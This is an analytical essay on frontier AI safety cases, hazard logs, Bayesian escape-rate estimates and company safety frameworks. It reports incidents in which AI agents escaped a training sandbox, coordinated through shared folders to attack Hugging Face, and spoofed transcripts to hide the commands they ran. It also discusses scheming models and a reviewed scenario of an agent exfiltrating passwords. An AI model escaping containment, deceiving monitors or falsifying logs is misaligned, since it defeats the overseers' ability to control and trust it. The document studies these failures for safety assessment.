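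Repairing the repository may not have restored the earlier level of risk either. The research model had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI does not say how much the model learned from them, but the possibility that it did is a good reason to reassess a model as well as the software it exploited.

Feedback worked better in another case at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The tests before deployment had not caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

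The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants all developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To calculate a failure rate, OpenAI would need both an accurate count of incidents and a record of how many comparable runs passed without one.

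The agents can also corrupt the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful spoofing, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the cases were small in scale. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. But this would not correct a transcript that was false from the start, so the company with the coding agent should compare the agent's log with the service's own record of what changed.

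### Whether the hazard was foreseeable

The external review of DeepMind's safety case came out on 27 April 2026, 11 days before the first near miss in OpenAI's report. In one scenario in its Appendix F, a safety researcher tests an agent in a badly configured sandbox that has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects passwords and sensitive code, sends some of the passwords outside, and establishes itself on an external system. The reviewers considered the scenario moderately plausible and advised developers to treat human error as a normal condition.

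This resembles Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations more than OpenAI's July incident, in which the agents had to break through network controls. The reviewers also warned that many copies of a model, each with limited access, could coordinate through shared resources to do what no copy could do alone. They did not know whether agents could already communicate this way, and recommended checking as deployment grew.

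These passages support the claim that the hazard was foreseeable. The reviewers had no access to OpenAI's or DeepMind's internal systems, yet they identified the sandbox as a route to severe harm before the July attack. They listed only a handful of routes, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

One of METR's investigators titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That surprise is compatible with the reviewers' warning, because predicting that a sandbox might leak is much easier than predicting that 700 agents would organise an attack through folder names. The simpler prediction is enough to justify stronger controls in a hazard log.

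A log entry would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI's report lists unauthorised outbound network activity among the risks that its controls were meant to address, so the company already knew about that part of the hazard. It had based the controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, and the models proved more capable than those controls could handle. In June, staff saw agents using the message board and let the run continue. An entry would have helped only if it had led someone to test the sandbox against the new model or had required staff to stop the run. OpenAI is also the only source for these near misses, because METR's investigation concentrated on the week of the attack and did not examine the earlier incidents from training.

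### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the sandbox or contact agents they should be isolated from. These attempts test the assumptions that failed in July, and OpenAI can repeat them whenever a stronger model becomes available.

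Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had made a similar point in July. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she wrote that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing. She also objected to calling the models "rogue", because she attributed what they did to a faulty reward for a task that people had set them. Her description is more useful in a hazard log than "rogue", since engineers can correct a faulty reward or an impossible task.

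OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is a fairly easy test because the designers already know what happened, so the September incident is better evidence. Monitoring flagged that escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post.

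So detection had improved by September, but a model still found a way out of its sandbox two months after the first attack. OpenAI's estimate of how often a sandbox fails should reflect both incidents, even though the second did much less damage.

### Updating the estimate after one failure

The company with the coding agent also has a sandbox, a copy of the service where it plants dangerous changes to test its barriers. The hazard log therefore needs another entry, H-02, because a planted change can reach the live service. Suppose the company estimated the chance of such an escape at 1 in 10,000 per test run, and one then happened in the first 200 runs.

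A simple Bayesian method treats the original estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier runs. The company then adds the new evidence:

updated estimate = (earlier escapes + 1) ÷ (earlier runs + 200)

The result depends on how much evidence supported the original figure:

| Evidence behind the original 1 in 10,000 | Updated estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10,000 runs, with 1 escape | 1 in 5,100 | 2 times |
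| Worth 1,000 runs, with 0.1 escapes | About 1 in 1,100 | 9 times |
| Worth 100 runs, with 0.01 escapes | About 1 in 300 | 34 times |

The fractions of an escape are a way of giving an opinion a weight. If the company based its 1 in 10,000 on a few engineers' confidence in the sandbox, the last row is the most appropriate. At 200 runs a year, the expected number of escapes rises from 0.02 to about 0.67 a year. An escaped change has already bypassed the automated checks and the second engineer, so only staged rollout and automatic rollback remain. If those two fail independently, the result is

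0.67 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0034 severe outages a year

which is about 17 times the target. Before the escape, the same calculation gave 0.0001, or half the target.

Old test runs should count for less if they used a weaker model. Ten thousand clean runs with last year's version may provide only as much evidence as a hundred with this year's, because the new version may find routes that the old one could not. The company also has to decide what to count. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, so it would be wrong to count them as 700 independent failures, or to count the other agents in the same test as thousands of independent successes.

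Closing the route that the change took may not be enough to justify restoring the company's original estimate of 1 in 10,000. In July, OpenAI's agents found another flaw within days of the repairs. Starting from the last row of the table, the company would need about 9,800 further runs without an escape to bring its estimate back to 1 in 10,000, which would take 49 years at its usual pace. It would do better to remove every network connection between the copy and the live service, then have each new model version try to find any that the engineers missed.

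## What developers publish and what the law asks for

After a test change escapes, the company with the coding agent can correct the estimate in its hazard log, but its customers can't check the correction because the log is internal. People outside a frontier AI company likewise have to rely on what the company chooses or is legally required to publish. Much of this consists of safety frameworks.

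### Two frameworks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe harm. The company began rewriting it last summer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

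The two documents set different thresholds for harm. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so its financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher.

OpenAI's governance framework covers four categories of hazard: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A hazard outside these categories is not covered, however much harm it could cause. For example, an agent might accidentally set a timeout too short in a configuration file. The closest category is loss of control, which OpenAI defines as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, or as conduct that would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it. The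 timeout mistake fits neither part of this definition, since engineers can still shut down the agent and the mistake would not be a crime.

The Preparedness Framework would probably exclude the mistake too. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Faulty updates took down large systems before coding agents existed, so the risk is hardly new. Requiring risks to be measurable also excludes hazards that would stay in a hazard log. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a separate list of research categories, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

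### The published documents against the chain of records

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes protocols for severe risks from the most capable models, built around capability thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the framework's new capability levels (TCLs) and stricter security standard. It finds the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

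The table compares these documents with the chain of records. The OpenAI column covers the governance framework's chapter on assessing and reducing risk. The Google DeepMind column combines the company's framework with the external reviewers' findings on its safety case for scheming.

| Record | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Not mentioned for individual deployments | Not published in enough detail to show what the case covers |
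| Hazard log | Categories published; risk scenarios said to exist | Summarised as three threat models |
| Risk estimates | Said to exist for three of the four categories | Not published |
| Risk target | Severity published, without a probability | Described in words, without figures |
| Criticality class | Nearest equivalent published: capability tiers | Nearest equivalent published: capability levels |
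| Safety requirements | Summarised as types of safeguard | Not linked to the evaluations |
| Tests | Summarised | Published in detail |
| Fault tree | Not mentioned | Not published |
| Residual risk and its acceptance | Written justification said to exist | No quantitative summary published |

The entries marked "said to exist" refer to records that outsiders can't see. OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it must have numbers or ratings for them. It also says that it writes down why the risk from a model is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. DeepMind's reviewers asked for such conditions. OpenAI may have done more of this work than its public documents show, but readers can't judge its quality.

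OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced that risk. But it publishes no figure for "acceptable", so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The coding agent's board committee could compare the residual risk with a target because its record contained one.

Other companies can use some of the published detail. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. When it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a new tier, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had reached that tier. To define its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, it compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise when a rival releases a stronger model.

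The tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, but the middle one is directly relevant to the coding agent because it includes models that can insert hidden flaws "that survive expert review". If a supplier reported that its model had reached this tier, the company should assume that its second engineer would miss most deliberate sabotage, despite the reviewer's 20% limit for dangerous changes in general.

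### OpenAI's guidance on safety cases for training

Frameworks mostly concern decisions about finished models, but the attack on Hugging Face came from models under test inside OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidance for an earlier stage, training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and learns to behave in ways that score well. OpenAI ideally wants this documentation to become a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". But it doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

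OpenAI divides the guidance into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express describes alignment training, containment and monitoring as three pillars. Alignment training is meant to make the model less likely to misbehave, containment limits what it can reach if it does, and monitoring alerts people in time to intervene. In the coding agent example, alignment training would reduce the number of dangerous changes, while containment and monitoring would act as barriers after the agent makes one.

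The guidance covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by OpenAI's staff or customers, so it would not cover the coding agent in use. A safety case for training can support a later one for deployment, since a record of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task) is a warning about how the model may behave after deployment. The deployment case would still need its own system description.

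The next table shows how close the guidance comes to testable safety requirements. It lists the main measures as described by The Indian Express and by a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The hazards are inferred from the measures.

| Measure | Hazard it appears to address | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | The model learns to disguise its intentions | A check that no grader receives the reasoning |
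| Set blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests | Test results do not reflect ordinary behaviour | A figure for each threshold |
| Attack the sandboxes and every service the model could touch | The model escapes | A required strength of attack and a pass mark |
| Store transcripts so that nobody can alter them | Investigators rely on false evidence | An attempt to change a stored transcript |
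| Monitor actions as they happen, with high recall | A harmful action goes unnoticed | A minimum share of harmful actions to catch |
| Pause a run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Harm occurs while the alert waits | A time limit and a planted alert |
| Make later uses of a misaligned model's output easy to find | Bad behaviour spreads to other models | A sample of outputs to trace |

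The measures on graders, transcripts and automatic pauses come closest to safety requirements, because a tester can record a pass or fail once the developer has settled a few details. "High recall" means that the monitor should catch a large share of harmful actions, but it is only an aim until the developer sets a number. All seven measures can be traced to a plausible hazard, but none, as the two reports describe them, can be traced to a risk target such as a maximum frequency of escapes. A developer could therefore carry out every measure without knowing whether together they reduce the risk enough.

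OpenAI had already adopted a more exact rule in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

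An auditor could test this rule by planting a violation and timing the response. The rule allows about an hour between detection and pause, which would have been quick enough in July. The coding agent would submit about 11 more changes in that hour, so the company would need a shorter limit. The rule also applies only after the monitor detects something, so the missing detection rate matters more than the 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. To decide under ALARP whether that cost is reasonable, someone would have to estimate how much the monitoring reduces the risk.

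IT之家 reports that the guidance also calls for several senior managers to review each safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with the power to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. A bad run would go ahead only if every reviewer missed the problem or let it pass, but these failures could have a common cause, since all the reviewers work for a company that wants its next model.

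By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, and a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. That is rapid progress from an aspiration, although OpenAI could have achieved it partly by calling documents "safety cases" even though they fall short of the September ideal. The November post is also less strict about independent checks. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

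### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), is the most detailed comparison of frameworks so far. It scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. This is the assessment that gave OpenAI 0% on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. For each company on each criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning, and suggestions for improvement, so a company that disputes a score can see which passage it rests on.

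Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the enterprise AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
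| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

A company could greatly improve its governance score by copying its competitors, but copying would help much less with risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk targets and the thresholds that follow from them, because even the best practice in the industry reaches only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing frontier AI risk do not exist yet. In risk identification, most companies concentrated on categories they already had and scored near zero for looking for unknown risks. Hazard analysts found the same gap in workshops and lists of threat models.

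The frameworks are also loosely worded. Companies often write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Some measure their risk against competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Google DeepMind still promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". This wording leaves room for judgement in a young field, but it also means no outsider could show that the company had broken its promise.

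Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve judgement and measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that companies may not do what their documents promise. A company could score highly for a well-written framework it ignores, or score badly despite being careful because it publishes little. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, and experts with a different view of good risk management would choose other criteria.

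An average score is better for comparing companies than for judging safety, because a single missing record can make a safety argument fail, however complete the others are. If the 65 criteria had equal weight, omitting one completely would lower a company's score by about 1.5 points. But in the coding agent example, leaving out a shared cause of failure that affects 1% of dangerous changes would make the residual risk look about 100 times smaller than it is.

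The scores are also becoming out of date. Since the assessment appeared, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, Google DeepMind has moved to version 3.1 and OpenAI has added its governance framework. Someone would have to score the new documents to find out whether they are better.

### What the law requires

Laws have begun to require these previously voluntary documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including when they use their models internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

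SB 53's penalty gives companies a reason to publish a framework but also a reason to keep it vague, unless regulators start to treat vagueness as a failing. A company that promises to pause within 30 minutes of an alert breaks its promise if it takes 31 minutes, but it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to respond "as appropriate".

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by signing the code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety and security framework and a report on each covered model. OpenAI's governance framework, the public summary of its EU framework, follows the steps of the code's safety chapter. The company describes scenarios in which a model could lead to harm, estimates the risk, sorts models into risk tiers,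 and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The scenarios correspond roughly to entries in a hazard log, the tiers to criticality classes, and the decision to the acceptance of residual risk.

Australia intends to legislate too. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan, announced on 10 November, for mandatory frameworks, independent evaluation and rapid notification of incidents, which a new regulator would enforce. The government has not published a draft law, a start date or the thresholds for deciding which companies the law would cover.

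The US government has so far relied on a voluntary accord with six companies. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

These rules reach different readers, as the table shows.

| Rule | Records the company must make | What others see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
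| EU code of practice | Framework, risk scenarios, tiers, acceptance decision, model report | AI Office: framework and model report | A summary of the framework |
| California's SB 53 | Framework that also covers internal use | State authorities: critical safety incidents | The framework |
| Australia's plan | Framework and security controls | Government: incidents; independent evaluators: the model | The framework |
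| US accord (voluntary) | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | External auditor by 31 December 2026; a board committee by 31 January | The planned process for internal controls |

The EU arrangement could give a regulator much more information than the public gets. A regulator that has read the model report can ask for the reasoning behind an acceptance decision, while a customer has only the summary. Under the US accord, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so it may start by checking each company against rules that the company is still writing.

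Incident reports can correct a hazard log, as the near misses at OpenAI should have done. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, an official review recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting with deadlines and explore legal protection for people who report near misses. Piper Alderman notes that the announced plan does not limit how authorities may use the information in incident reports. Without such limits, a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it will be tempted to decide that the incident was not reportable.

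California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be an early sign of how much safety promises bind a company. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

SB 53 and the EU duties described here apply to the developers of the most capable models. Neither would require a cloud company that buys a model and lets it edit server settings to write a hazard log, and the supplier's framework would not substitute for one.

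### A standards body that has yet to open

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to create some of the shared standards that frontier AI lacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September, and that the body is modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight.

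The safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that it would set practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies have already made. It would also support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on the same reporting. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

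Benchmarks for existing commitments could help with the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticise. If SAFA defined "high recall" for a monitor, an auditor could check different companies' monitors against the same figure. But the companies that must meet the benchmarks would also set them, and they have an interest in figures they can already reach. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA could shut out competitors, especially developers of open-source models. Meta opposes industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should answer for the safety of its own products.

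As of early December, there was no confirmed launch. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also joined eight other companies and six countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced.

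At the end of November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable models may become. Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers could pass the first limit only when they could monitor their models well enough. This monitoring condition resembles a safety requirement because it concerns whether a barrier works. OpenAI did not specify in the proposal who would enforce the limits.

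Perplexity is an incomplete measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code. A limit based on perplexity might also have missed the persistence that made OpenAI's research model dangerous in July.

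## What an outside reviewer can conclude with and without the records

An outside reviewer of a frontier safety case usually gets an argument and some test results, and has to guess what most of the records behind them contain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a six-person team's attempt to review Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro under these conditions. METR has had much more access at Anthropic and reached firmer conclusions, though it based them partly on evidence from elsewhere.

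### The argument DeepMind made

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the case in 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They suppose that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. They then argue that it still could not cause severe harm by scheming, or pursuing those goals covertly. In simplified form, the argument runs:

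1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.
2. DeepMind will oversee its AI at least as closely as it oversees people.
3. So a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.
4. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth or the awareness.
6. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

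The tests support only step 5. Five of them measure stealth and eleven measure situational awareness. The other steps depend on earlier research and DeepMind's reasoning. The argument has the advantage of not requiring proof that the model is aligned, which is a harder problem. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, and commend DeepMind for releasing the tests.

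The "or" in step 5 makes the case easier to argue but also easier to refute. The reviewers doubt that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm, since a detailed prompt, for example, could make up for poor awareness. They recommend arguing that the model lacks both, so that the conclusion would still hold if one ability turned out to be enough.

### Six people, one day a week

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail.

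They also assumed from the start that their job was to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Nancy Leveson recommends this attitude as a remedy for confirmation bias, because the people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it. It probably helped them find faults, but it also makes the number of faults weak evidence of how this case compares with others. Robin Bloomfield, who co-developed the Assurance 2.0 method, was one of the six, and some of the faults are departures from that method's conventions.

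The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing records. Instead, they spent much of their time building their own versions.

### What the reviewers built instead

The reviewers could not tell what decision the safety case was meant to support. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but they found no clear statement that DeepMind had used it to approve the model. They listed 14 possible purposes, ranging from justifying deployment to heading off regulation. The purpose matters because someone approving a deployment has to decide whether to accept an unresolved doubt, while researchers can publish it and leave it for later.

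The case also does not define severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind researchers describe it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". They exclude a self-driving car crash and leave the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a figure, so they looked at existing rules. New York's RAISE Act, as they summarise it, covers death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or property damage above $1 billion. A scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority puts severe harm at billions of pounds, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

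This definition is sensible, but it is not DeepMind's. A reviewer who supplies a missing definition judges a slightly different claim from the one the developer made, and DeepMind could fairly reply that it never promised to prevent every billion-dollar loss.

Besides the eleven-component model of the system, the reviewers worked out ways an AI inside Google could cause severe harm, which they used in place of a hazard log. Some require a misaligned model, while others begin with an employee's mistake. One that begins with a mistake closely resembles the coding agent example. In it, an engineer uses a coding agent on systems close to live services. The agent changes a setting such as a rate limit and submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes the automated checks, and a code reviewer approves it. Under normal variation in traffic, the new setting then causes a cascading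 failure that cuts off airlines, payment firms and hospitals.

The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary for this route and two others that start with human error, so DeepMind's tests cannot rule these routes out. The reviewers rate all three as moderately plausible without further safeguards, but they had no internal data to check that judgement.

DeepMind had not graded the system's criticality, so the reviewers did this too, using the three factors car makers use. They put severity in the highest class. Exposure was substantial even if only DeepMind's staff used the model, and higher if all of Google did. Controllability was uncertain, because a scheming model would by definition be hard to catch and DeepMind had said little about its oversight. The reviewers therefore graded the system as highly critical. In aviation or the car industry, such a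 system would need formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence, and an independent assessment.

The reviewers did not assign an ASIL, the letter rating in the car makers' standard. The missing description matters because that rating depends partly on exposure. With the worst severity and controllability, a system is rated ASIL D at the highest exposure level but ASIL B two exposure levels lower. How strict the evidence must be could therefore depend on how many Google teams use the model, a number DeepMind's case does not include.

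### How far the counter-examples reach

DeepMind says it supports step 1 of the argument with "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees. They countered this comparison with the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading losses, in each of which one change passed ordinary controls and did enormous damage.

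These examples only partly fit, because step 1 is about sabotage and nobody at either firm was trying to do harm. DeepMind could accept both examples and keep its argument about scheming. But the claim at the top of its diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm, by scheming or otherwise. The reviewers understand that DeepMind chose this wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence against that assumption.

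A third example, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is a better test of step 1. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one trader under ordinary oversight, Jérôme Kerviel, deliberately hid unauthorised positions from its controls. If DeepMind replied that anyone who gets away with so much must be among the most skilled, it would be treating success alone as proof of exceptional skill, and no example could ever count against step 1.

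Step 4 has a similar weakness. DeepMind cites two works for the view that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers accept that one, by Ajeya Cotra, shows why deliberate scheming would need some situational awareness, but it does not specify how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways alignment can fail without any situational awareness, and DeepMind leaves this out when citing it.

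### Questions the reviewers could not answer

DeepMind gave no risk target or criticality class, so the reviewers had no agreed standard for how much evidence would be enough, though they could still judge how much there was. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think most of the useful evidence from the five stealth tests comes from two of them. One appendix treats two of the others as close to neutral, but another treats the same two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

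Suppose, for illustration, that the verdict of "weak" support for the claim about deployment means the test results are twice as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. A reader who was 50% confident that the model lacks the ability would move to 67%, and one who was 90% confident would move to 95%. Their conclusions still depend heavily on what they believed before the tests. Records of the model's design, training and oversight could justify the higher starting point, but DeepMind's case includes hardly any. Even at 95%, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model has the ability, and there is no target for judging whether that is tolerable.

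The reviewers could not determine the remaining risk either. They listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, but it had not published an estimate of the risk from each of those or a reason for accepting it. The reviewers did not try to assess confidence in the case as a whole, because they think this is most useful once the argument is sound and its defeaters have been dealt with.

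Test results alone can establish little, as the coding agent example shows. Suppose a hospital that relies on the cloud service hires a reviewer, and the company shares only the results of its barrier tests, in which the barriers caught all 131 planted changes. The reviewer can confirm that each barrier met its limit, but cannot tell how many dangerous changes the agent makes or whether one cause could defeat all four barriers. Depending on the answers, severe outages could occur at half the rate the company's target allows or at 50 times that rate, and the reviewer does not know the target. With the company's risk estimate, target and fault tree, the reviewer could at least question the company's answers.

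The review therefore shows that the published argument did not justify a high-stakes deployment, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### In DeepMind's defence

The reviewers themselves provide much of the case's defence. The case may have been a piece of research, but the reviewers held it to the standard of a deployment decision, a demanding standard for a paper whose main contribution may have been a set of tests. DeepMind's later Frontier Safety Framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If DeepMind made its decision on other grounds, many of the missing records were never supposed to be in this paper. The citation in the model card weakens this defence, because it suggests that the research was part of the reason for releasing the model.

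DeepMind may also have records that it has not published. The reviewers say only that they had no access to any. A company that runs Search and Android presumably has access controls and incident procedures, whether or not its safety researchers describe them. But an outsider can't give the company credit for records without knowing that they exist. DeepMind could have listed them and explained their role without revealing their contents.

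The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. That is a reason not to single out DeepMind, but it does not strengthen the argument. A developer that publishes no safety case avoids this kind of criticism, and the reviewers worried that their paper might discourage others from publishing.

### What METR learned from more access

Anthropic has given an outside reviewer much more. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy and published METR's assessment with it.

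For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which took about ten weeks, METR read the unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR also used an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the developer to confirm or not. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way likely to reduce a dangerous ability without anyone noticing. METR had tried such a checklist with OpenAI shortly before. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its GPT-5 test results were not misleading.

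One of Anthropic's answers shows both the use and the weakness of a checklist. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning, and training that penalises certain statements could make it less revealing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. There is no reason to think the first answer was dishonest, but if METR had accepted it, the error would have become part of the evidence.

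METR had planned to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but spoke to only one before publishing. It also had no direct way to verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models. The review still improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones.

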